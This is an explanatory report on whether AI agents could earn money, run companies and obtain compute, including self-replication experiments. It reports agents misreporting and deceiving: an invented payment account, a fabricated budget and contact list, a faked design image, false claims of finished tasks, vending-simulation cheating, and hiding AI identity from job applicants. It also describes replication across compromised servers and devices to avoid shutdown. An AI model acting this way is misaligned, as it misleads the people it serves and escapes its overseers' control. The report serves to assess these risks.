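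By Anthropic's account, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800 in roughly a month. The steepest drop came after Claudius bought metal cubes, which staff had requested as a joke, and priced them below cost. It also offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

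Avoiding these mistakes required little business knowledge. Claudius could find suppliers and knew what a profit margin was, but it gave in when customers pressed it. Developers train chatbots to help whoever is talking to them, and a shopkeeper who gives every customer what they ask for will lose money.

In the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better records of what it had paid, and an AI manager. The shop expanded to New York and London, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Claudius remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, until a member of staff pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

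A trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went much worse, because the reporters set out to talk the AI into giving things away. According to Futurism, the AI shopkeeper started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. An agent that trades with the public will meet people who try the same thing, some of them for profit.

The second phase is the best evidence here that an AI can run a real shop without steadily losing money. It does not show that an agent can cover its own costs, because Anthropic supplied the model and its engineers kept improving the shop's software whenever something went wrong. Both would be large expenses for a snack business.

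Newer models seem less likely to lose money by being too generous to customers. TechRepublic reported that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six simulated contests against other models. Paying so little in refunds would help an agent keep its money, but it might also drive customers away.

### Freelance projects

Online freelance work would suit an agent better than a shop, since it needs no stock and no one to fill a machine. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on the freelance site Upwork. The projects included product designs, floor plans, animations, music and data analysis. A typical project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

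Each agent received the client's brief and files and had to produce finished work. Three trained evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

Manus, the best agent in 2025, did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, so it mostly succeeded at cheaper jobs. Evaluators judged 46% of all the agents' submissions to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, and found corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Failures included delivering an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did best at sound editing, logos, written reports and charts.

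Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about double Opus 4.8's 8.3%. The newer agents had professional design software, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticised the work until that agent approved it or the budget ran out.

A higher pass rate doesn't necessarily mean a profit, because the agent pays for failed attempts too. If each project pays the average of $633 and rejected work earns nothing, the agent's average income per attempt is $633 times its pass rate. That income can be compared with the most the testers let the agent spend. The cap for Manus comes from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the others come from the Center for AI Safety.

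| Agent | Pass rate | Average income per attempt | Spending cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

An agent that always spent up to the cap would lose money with three of the four and roughly break even with Opus 4.8. The testers set the newer caps high enough that most projects finished without reaching them, so actual spending was lower and some of these agents may have covered their costs. But the table's income figures are probably too high. Manus earned a little over $7 per attempt, less than half the figure in the table, because the projects it passed paid less than average. Clients might also expect to pay less for work by an AI.

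An agent could improve its odds of making a profit by choosing its jobs. If it took only audio editing and chart-making jobs, it would waste far less money on work it couldn't do. The Center for AI Safety found that newer models' pass rates don't fall on projects that took people longer, so long, well-paid projects may be better value than short ones.

To choose well, though, the agent has to know when its work is good, and that is a weak point. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, misshapen block. An agent that trusted such a judge would send clients about two bad projects for every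 good one, which would hurt its reviews.

The test also skips a freelancer's first task, getting hired, and leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the projects are so clearly defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession's work. The strongest models still do poorly on less clearly defined work. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

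However, a lone agent only needs enough small jobs that it can do cheaply and well, even if it can't match an employee. Freelance work is a much more plausible source of such jobs than it was in 2025, given the jump from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year.

### Agents with their own wallets

A few developers have tried to build agents that hold their own money. They normally use cryptocurrency, because anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend from it, whereas a bank would ask for a person's identity documents.

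Conway Research released one such program, Automaton, in 2026. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, a critical analysis of the project, describes how it works. The program creates a wallet, looks for paid work, and spends the proceeds on computing. It stops when it runs out of money. It can change its own code while it runs, and if it does well enough, it can start "child" agents, which inherit its rules and have to support themselves.

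Three fixed rules require the agent to avoid harming anyone, earn its living honestly, and guard its reasoning and strategy from strangers. COAI Research doubts that an agent about to run out of money would follow such rules. This worry is reasonable, since models in the vending simulation cheated even though they were making good profits on average. COAI Research also thinks that current versions probably lack the ability to do serious harm. Its analysis includes no figures for any Automaton's earnings.

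Qu and colleagues place such agents on a scale with four levels:

1. The agent uses tools, but a person pays for everything.
2. It covers its own costs, but it runs in one place, so whoever hosts it can still stop it.
3. It sets up copies elsewhere faster than people can shut them down.
4. It also changes its methods when markets or rules change.

Automaton has features meant for all of the upper levels, but only its accounts can show whether it has reached even the second.

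Qu and colleagues argue that agents at the top of the scale are a near-term possibility, partly because the separate technologies already exist. Their evidence on income is thin. They cite the Remote Labor Index to show that agents complete freelance projects, although the best agent in the original study failed on 97.5% of them. They also cite a report of an agent that wrote over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. If each post took 2,000 output tokens, the writing alone would have cost $160 at Fable 5.2's price. A cheaper model would leave more profit, but the agent would still have to find readers for 2,000 new posts a week.

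Qu and colleagues think agents can cover their costs on a range of individual tasks, but they acknowledge an "evidence gap" because most tests set one isolated task at a time, whereas a self-funding agent would have to find work continuously in a changing market. Websites may ban the agent for being a machine. Fraudsters may also hide instructions in a message or web page to trick it into sending them its money. Claudius's customers demonstrated a less malicious version of this danger.

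An agent can hold a lot of money without having solved these problems. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on Twitter with its creator's help. Other people then launched a joke cryptocurrency, which the chatbot promoted, and the chatbot's holdings were soon worth millions of dollars on paper. This wealth came from a gift and speculation rather than from selling work.

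An agent's real earnings are what remains in its wallet after subtracting gifts, start-up money, gains on tokens, and any bills its creator paid. For example, an agent might have $60,000, of which $50,000 came from a donor, $9,000 from a rise in a token's price, and $1,000 from customers. If its creator paid $1,500 for servers, the business lost $500, yet the agent could truthfully advertise that its wallet had grown by $10,000 since the donation. A convincing claim of self-funding would need accounts like this over many months, and they would have to include agents that ran out of money, because otherwise people would hear mostly about the lucky ones.

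Crime could make it easier for the agent to cover its costs, because theft doesn't depend on satisfying customers. But crime also gives victims, companies and the police a reason to find the agent and cut it off.

In a 2025 paper, Bill Marino and Ari Juels, a co-director of the academic cryptocurrency research group IC3, argued that giving AI agents access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts could create new kinds of harm. A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that makes payments automatically when its conditions are met. A bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, but often nobody can do either with a cryptocurrency wallet or a smart contract, so people may be unable to undo what an agent has done with its money. Marino and Juels called for more technical research on preventing such harms before developers give agents this access more widely.

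Their argument doesn't depend on the agent being profitable. An agent with donated money could pay people or fund a harmful scheme until the money ran out. But to stay running, it must keep paying for a server or a model, and the supplier can refuse to serve it no matter how much money it has.

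## Can it set up organisations and direct people?

An AI agent with enough money to rent a shop still can't do so in its own name, because a lease is a contract and only a legal person can make one. A legal person is anyone or anything that can legally own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Software is not a legal person. Human beings are, and so are companies, even though a company has no mind or body.

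A company would be very useful to an agent because it can hold property, sign leases, open bank accounts, employ staff and outlast its founders. The agent would need either a company whose owners let the agent make the decisions or one with no people in charge.

### A company with no members

Lawyers have argued for more than a decade about whether American law already allows a company with nobody in charge. They have focused mostly on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement.

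In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that software could control an LLC after every member had left. Bitcoin already let software hold money without a bank, and he thought a memberless LLC would let it act through a company that is a legal person, even though the software itself is not one. In his scheme, a founder sets up the company with an operating agreement that commits it to follow a particular program's decisions, then gives up membership while the agreement stays in force.

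Tying a company to a program's decisions has ordinary precedents. A loan agreement can set the interest rate by a published index that neither side controls, and the borrower still owes the interest. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Bayern (2016) made the general point that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to the states of an algorithm. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he mentioned a colleague who was due a pay rise through a bulk computer process. The amount was binding, although possibly no human knew it. According to *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021), the program doesn't have to be intelligent, so one that only reorders stock would do.

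Bayern thinks a robot can, for practical purposes, buy real estate through a company, though he admits that probably all of a hundred lawyers would say it can't. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) answers critics who expect courts to find a way to block this. Some think his reading of the statutes goes too far beyond anything in legal experience. Others expect judges to fear a robot takeover, or to hold that the law exists to promote human rights. He rejects all of these objections as predictions of what courts would do.

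The wording of company law raises a more specific problem. Delaware, for example, generally dissolves an LLC that has lost its last member unless somebody steps in to continue it. Bayern's argument works only if an operating agreement can override such rules, which may be possible in some states and not in others. As a fallback, he questions whether members make any difference if they have no power, and compares a memberless company with one whose thousands of members can act only if they all agree (Bayern, 2019). He adds that American states normally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, so a company valid in one state could probably operate in others.

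Another obstacle, which Powell describes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, is that agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, requires both sides to be legal persons. Software therefore can't be a company's agent the way a human manager can. American law does bind businesses to orders that their automated systems place, but it treats the system as the business's tool. If a memberless company ordered a thousand chips, the supplier might ask whose tool the software was. For Bayern's argument to hold, a court would have to accept that the company itself was using it.

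Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepted that such companies were possible and thought them dangerous. In a 2018 article for a legal newspaper, LoPucki wrote that legal scholars agreed anyone could legally put an algorithm in control of a corporation. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) predicts that companies with no human controllers would have their greatest advantage over human-run companies in crime and terrorism. One reason is that a program can't go to prison. Another is that owning a company would give the program an identity to trade under, so its customers might never learn that no human was involved. LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this, because they often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration somewhere less strict.

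No court appears to have ruled on a memberless company under software control, and Bayern says that everything in law is open to dispute. In the nearest cases, courts allowed claims against decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are groups that hold money and take votes through smart contracts. In 2023 a federal court in California decided that a regulator could sue Ooki DAO as a person, and entered judgment against it after it failed to appear. In 2024 another judge there let a case go ahead on the basis that Lido DAO might be a partnership, which could make some of its large investors personally liable.

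Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets a DAO register as an LLC, with either its members or a smart contract as the manager. A smart contract can be the manager only if it can be updated, and the organisation dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. It must also have a registered agent in the state, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for it. The Marshall Islands recognised DAOs in 2022. The Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities* is sympathetic to the idea but concedes that such laws don't yet deal with a fully autonomous organisation. Nobody can read in advance what an AI model will decide, as people can with a smart contract's rules before they join.

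### States that rule out AI personhood

Other states have moved in the opposite direction. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or passed measures declaring that AI can't have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status.

| State | Position at the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
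| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024 |
| Oklahoma | House passed a bill 94–2 in March 2026 |
| Tennessee | Bill pending, after a 93–2 vote |
| Ohio, South Carolina, Washington, Missouri | Bills pending |

Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) reported the Tennessee vote in April. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, argued that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The Regulatory Review article calls the laws premature and too categorical because research on AI minds is still under way. But companies are legal persons without being conscious, so a state could settle the business question without deciding whether AI is conscious.

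Denying AI personhood would probably do little to stop a company like Bayern's, because the company is the legal person and the AI doesn't have to be one. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would do more. The Ohio House of Representatives' *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn* reports that the bill would bar AI from being an officer, property holder, employee or employer. BeInCrypto adds that it would bar AI from being a director or managing people at work, and would make a human criminally liable when an AI breaks the law. A rule against AI managers could also affect an ordinary company whose human owners had put an AI in charge of the staff. Federal legislation might override many state bills like this one before they take effect.

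### Where a person still has to appear

Whatever courts eventually decide about memberless companies, an American business needs a human being at several points:

- Formation. Bayern's method starts with an existing person or company that sets up the new one.
- Tax. A company that applies for a federal tax number generally has to name an individual who is responsible for it.
- Banking. Banks must identify at least one individual who controls a company before they open an account for it, and usually its main owners too.
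- Licences. Permits to sell alcohol, practise a profession or do electrical work often depend on a named person who has passed a check or an exam.
- Liability. A court can fine a company but can only imprison people, and a landlord may want a person to guarantee the rent of a new business.

Most of these rules are meant to stop people from committing fraud and evading tax, and legislators could change them. Until they do, a legally valid company with no members could still have trouble opening a bank account.

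### Fronts, owners and empty companies

An agent could get the use of an organisation in three ways, which differ mainly in who could take it away.

| Arrangement | Who holds the legal power | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Human front | A person who knowingly signs for the AI | The person quits, keeps the money or faces prosecution |
| Delegated company | Owners who leave the decisions to the AI | The owners change their minds or stop paying |
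| Memberless company | No human; the operating agreement puts software in control | A court, regulator or bank refuses to recognise it |

A human front is the simplest of these and the least secure. If the agent earns $50,000 and the front keeps it, the agent can't sue, because it isn't a legal person. It would have to rely on the front's loyalty, or on the front's hope of earning more.

Some companies use AI only as a tool, while others already let it coordinate their operations and set incentives for workers (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). Arbel's *How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and proposes an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. One purpose is to settle who is responsible when thousands of copies of a model are working and one of them breaks a contract. The company would be responsible for all of them, and its human owner would be on record. The company would also own the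 computing power and other resources that the AIs need, so they would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Arbel expects the company to end up behaving like a single actor that responds to fines and lawsuits.

That seems plausible if the AIs care about keeping what the company owns. But an A-corp would also give AIs a lawful way to gather computers, and its owner might not understand what the computers were for.

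Outsiders might not be able to tell a delegated company from one with no people. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's warning, made 40 years ago, that a company could one day lose all its people without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same.

There seems to be no documented case of a memberless company run by an AI agent. All the evidence on whether AI can direct people comes from projects in which a human organisation supported the agent.

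### Two parties in San Francisco

AI Digest runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which several agents work together on long projects. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat that visitors could once join. In 2025 four of the agents, running for two hours a day, wanted to write a story. After AI Digest hinted that this was unambitious, they added a party that somebody had suggested on Twitter. Their goal became to write the story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

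AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how the agents organised an event that 23 people attended on 18 June 2025. They wrote the story for it and made slides, a website and a sign-up form. They also promoted the event on Twitter and found a volunteer host, Larissa Schiavo, through one of their tweets.

The agents failed to find a venue. In 26 days, three of them sent venues a total of eight emails. One venue wanted $7,500, and the agents had no money, although OpenAI's o3 had told the others there was a budget. Later o3 made up a list of 93 contacts. All four agents spent four days looking for it, and kept looking after several people had told them it didn't exist. On day 20 AI Digest told them to give up on venues and pick a park. It also provided someone to stream the event, and Schiavo read out the slides.

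The agents held another event on 13 June 2026, with newer models and a lot more help. AI Digest set the goal this time and assigned Schiavo, an experienced organiser, to work with them. She offered them two venues, signed the rental agreement for the one they chose, went shopping and tested the equipment. The agents planned the programme, built the web pages and prepared the printed material. One of them spotted a wrong street number in the address before it went on the flyers. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came.

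AI Digest's *Village Echoes* reports that the agents struggled once the event began, though its day-by-day summary is AI-written and may contain mistakes. One agent took 69 seconds to answer its cue because it was reorganising its memory, and another went silent twice. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents confidently misidentified it as a utility knife, a piece of cloth or a strap, and a blank white rectangle. Claude Fable 5, which had done much of the preparation, missed the party because Anthropic had suspended access to the model under a US government export control directive. An organisation that depends on one company's model can therefore lose its agents suddenly.

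Attendance is a poor measure of the agents' progress, since it depends on publicity and on what else people have to do that evening. Their preparation is a better measure, and it seems to have improved. In 2025 the agents lost days to things that didn't exist, while in 2026 they had a detailed plan and found errors in it. But getting a venue was the hardest part of the earlier event, and in 2026 Schiavo did most of that for them. The best evidence that the agents could recruit people by themselves is still the tweet through which they found her, and the novelty of the experiment must have helped.

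### A shop with an AI manager

In 2026, Andon Labs, which had worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, gave an agent much more authority. It leased a shop in San Francisco for three years and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of opening it and running it profitably. Luna had $100,000 to spend, a company card and internet access. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna set the prices and opening hours, chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April.

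Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed people by phone. It offered some of them work after one call of 5 to 15 minutes. It told some applicants that it was an AI only when they asked, and said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it might put good candidates off. It turned down computer science students who had no experience in shops.

Fortune (2026) reported that Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* adds that Andon Labs owns the shop, so Luna has only limited, delegated authority over it. The workers accepted an AI as their boss knowing that a human employer would pay them regardless of what the AI did. An agent with no company behind it would have to win that trust another way, such as by paying in advance.

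Managing the staff was harder for Luna than hiring them. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, and one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna only gave warnings and arranged extra training. This roughly matched *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, which had promised that Luna would work with an employee who performed badly before it considered firing them. Andon Labs finally told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and decide whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner".

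The Next Web concluded that every important decision so far had followed a human prompt. That seems too harsh about the hiring, which Luna worked out from a very general instruction to open a shop, but it is fair about the dismissal, because Luna did nothing decisive until someone reminded it of its own policy.

Other mistakes also came from poor memory or from being unable to see the shop. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 on sale. It tried to hire a painter who was in Afghanistan. It lost the staff rota the day after opening and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Two visitors from a Boston hospital found Luna offline, and the employee on duty had no authority to take payment. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. A reporter who visited in September found that the shop had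 no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In April, Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity, internet, job advertisements, accounts with bakeries and other wholesalers, and a permit for outdoor seating. Baristas make the coffee and take Mona's instructions over the messaging service Slack. By mid-May, Mona had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales. It had bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, along with tinned tomatoes that nothing on the menu used. On some days it failed to order bread, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

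*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in. The permit, the power supply and the bakery accounts are still good evidence that an agent can get ordinary institutions to deal with a business it runs. But Andon Labs had already supplied the legal identity and the money, which a lone agent would lack.

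Willison objects that such experiments waste the time of people who never agreed to take part. Mona sent the police a sketch of the outdoor seating although it had never seen the street, and the police sent the sketch back for revision. When Mona gets an order wrong, it often sends suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY". Willison compares this with the AI Village, where agents emailed unwanted thanks to the programmer Rob Pike, who was furious. Apart from the ethics, an agent that behaves like this will lose people's goodwill. A bakery might put up with it from an experiment in the news, but would have less patience with an unknown customer.

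### People for hire by the task

An agent can pay people for short jobs without employing them. RentAHuman, a website that its makers built in a day and a half in early 2026, lets AI agents hire people for jobs such as making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates, and receive cryptocurrency when the job is done.

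More than 776,000 people had signed up by July, according to the company. Many people seem willing to take instructions from software, or are at least curious about it, but sign-ups don't measure how much work there is. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself at $5 an hour and no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs himself, and one agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for a start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, as well as an email. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that he made no money in two days.

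It is also unclear how many of the employers are AI. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 jobs on the site and found that 99, about a third, came through the channels that software uses. The rest presumably came from people using the website. People may also have written some of the 99 and used a program to post them, so agents probably posted at most a third of the jobs through those channels.

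Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the jobs they thought abusive into six types, including credential fraud and impersonation. Splitting a harmful project into small jobs could keep each worker from knowing its purpose, which is how the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story gets people to help it. The weakness of this method is that in a complicated project, somebody has to check that each piece is right and that the pieces fit together. Luna failed at a simpler management task, keeping track of one employee's attendance.

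Rentahuman says it is working on larger projects, including an AI-managed laundromat, partly to learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover when something goes wrong. A laundromat would be a better test than a single errand because the same agent would have to deal with the same workers, machines and customers week after week.

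## Can it obtain the computers it runs on?

Even an agent with money and a company behind it runs on somebody's computers. To keep one copy running, it needs the weights, chips with enough memory to hold them, electricity, a network connection, and someone to pay for it all, knowingly or not. An agent that calls a company's model doesn't need its own weights or specialised chips, but the company can cut it off. If it runs an open-weight model instead, it has to find both itself, but then only the owner of the server can shut it down.

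A copy of an agent can be very small or very large. According to Willison, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and takes up 1.51 terabytes. The table compares it with a smaller model from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) and with an agent that copies only its text files, described in the online post *Personality self-replicators* (2026).

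| What the agent copies | Size | Time to send at 1 gigabit a second | What the copy runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenClaw agent's own text files | about 50 kilobytes | a fraction of a second | any small server, plus access to a company's model |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B | about 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.51 terabytes | 3.4 hours | at least 19 such chips |

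Compressing GLM-5.2 to half its size would reduce the number of chips it needs from 19 to ten, and newer chips have more memory. Even so, few of the world's computers could run it at a useful speed.

### The parts of replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a detailed test of the necessary skills in April 2025. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, divided autonomous replication into four abilities:

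- obtaining resources, meaning money or compute;
- getting hold of the model's weights;
- installing and starting copies on new machines;
- staying on those machines for long periods without coming back under human control.

RepliBench tested five leading models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when only the hardest versions were used. This is a fairly low bar, because a model that succeeds in just 7% of single attempts has about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. Ten attempts may be fine for installing software, but a cloud company might ban a customer after the second suspicious application.

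Models could already rent machines from cloud companies and take model weights from a computer with simple security. They struggled to set up copies that kept running reliably or to get past more realistic security, and none passed a customer identity check. So an agent with an open-weight model and some money could probably have rented a server in 2025 if the company didn't check its identity, but it would have had trouble keeping a copy running there.

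The scores may understate what the models could do. AISI's *RepliBench* summary page describes models that claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, and others that refused to continue once they noticed the setting was simulated. But a model that passes every part of the test might still fail to combine them. AISI meant the test mainly to show when a model can't replicate, since failing an essential part is good evidence that it would fail at the whole.

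Models improved quickly on these tests. Air and colleagues cite a later AISI report in which measured ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI saw no model spontaneously try to copy itself in any of its evaluations.

### From server to server

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence by telling each agent to break into a second machine, copy a model and its scaffold onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. The headline figures exclude the many runs that ended early because the model refused to take part. The last column of the table below includes them.

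| Model in charge | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Only the two Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models, whose weights are private, copied Qwen3.5-122B. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install another developer's model on a machine it has broken into. That ability would be enough to spread a program, but the copies would be much weaker than the agent that made them.

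Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of ability, especially for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing. For a Claude or GPT model, the rate for all runs, including refusals, is closer to what would happen if someone simply asked the model to do the task.

In one of the study's runs, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers stopped it. This one chain doesn't establish how often such runs would succeed. When the researchers tested the larger Qwen3.5-122B one stage at a time, it succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If those rates held in an unbroken run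 with one attempt at each stage, about one run in a thousand would complete all three.

The test conditions also made the task easier. Air and colleagues gave each target machine a single easy flaw and none of the usual defences, told the agent where to find the machines, and made sure they all had suitable chips and enough disk space. Outside a laboratory, an agent would first have to find such machines. The researchers think this is probably the main bottleneck, but they didn't test it.

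### Fifteen television boxes

If suitable servers are scarce, a copy might run on worse hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported on Anthropic's experiments with cheap household devices. They concluded that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across such devices on their own. No single test showed a model completing the whole process, though news reports often described the three main tests as if they were one.

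The researchers first tested whether the hardware could run a model at all. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that they bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each. No box had enough memory for Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, so the researchers split it into pieces themselves and installed and ran one on each box. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

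In the second test, a small model got another model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar device. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at this kind of task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

The third test measured whether GLM-5.2 could spread by reaching eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and setting up a working model on each. It reached all eight in four of five trials. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, adds that it reached seven in the fifth, and that the model it installed had only 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server throughout because the imitation devices were far too small for it, so switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

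The imitation devices also required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on what would happen in real homes. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, was more critical, pointing out that the researchers' own software had launched the programs and that the programs had instructions to spread. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and that "even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline".

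Kurtzer is right that nobody has demonstrated a small model spreading by itself. But the headline was a forecast, and Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). Their rough estimate is that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. Even if they are right about the date, real devices with passwords would still be harder than the test.

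### What the boxes could do for self-improvement

Suppose the 15 boxes had to write a report of 10,000 tokens:

- 10,000 tokens ÷ 0.39 tokens per second ≈ 25,600 seconds, or just over seven hours

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a news item about GLM-5.2, gives the model's output speed as 103 tokens a second. At that speed, the report would take 97 seconds. The commercial service is about 260 times as fast and runs a far larger model.

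Most useful work takes more than 10,000 tokens, because models write out a lot of reasoning before they answer. GLM-5.2 used about 43,000 tokens per task on one well-known set of benchmarks, which would take the boxes nearly 31 hours to generate. A simulated year of running a vending machine took 60–100 million output tokens. The boxes would need five to eight years to generate that many, so they couldn't keep up with the business.

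A larger network might still provide only modest computing power. The Kimwolf botnet controlled more than 2 million devices at its peak, many of them cheap television boxes. 华尔街见闻 reports an estimate by Anthropic's researchers that AI running on that many devices would have about the computing power of 40 H100s, a chip common in data centres. Instead of hijacking devices, an agent could rent 40 H100s, or five of the eight-chip servers in the earlier earnings example, for about $88,000 a month at $3 per chip per hour.

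Building such a network would also take time. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, a program that started on one group of 15 boxes would need about 51 days to reach 2 million, as long as it didn't run out of vulnerable devices and nobody fought back. The chips would also be spread across millions of homes with slow connections between them, so they would be a poor substitute for 40 chips in one building for any job that requires the chips to exchange a lot of data.

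The main advantage of the boxes is that nobody could switch them all off at once. They might work well for a program that only had to keep running or send spam, but they would be of very little use for building a better model.

A copy has the same weights as the original, so it is no more capable. Many copies can work at once, which is valuable if the work earns money or if the copies can divide up a research project. But if the original can't design a better training method, a thousand copies working separately will mostly fail in the same ways. The notes in Anthropic's second test did make later copies better at a task, but only by recording how to deal with particular devices.

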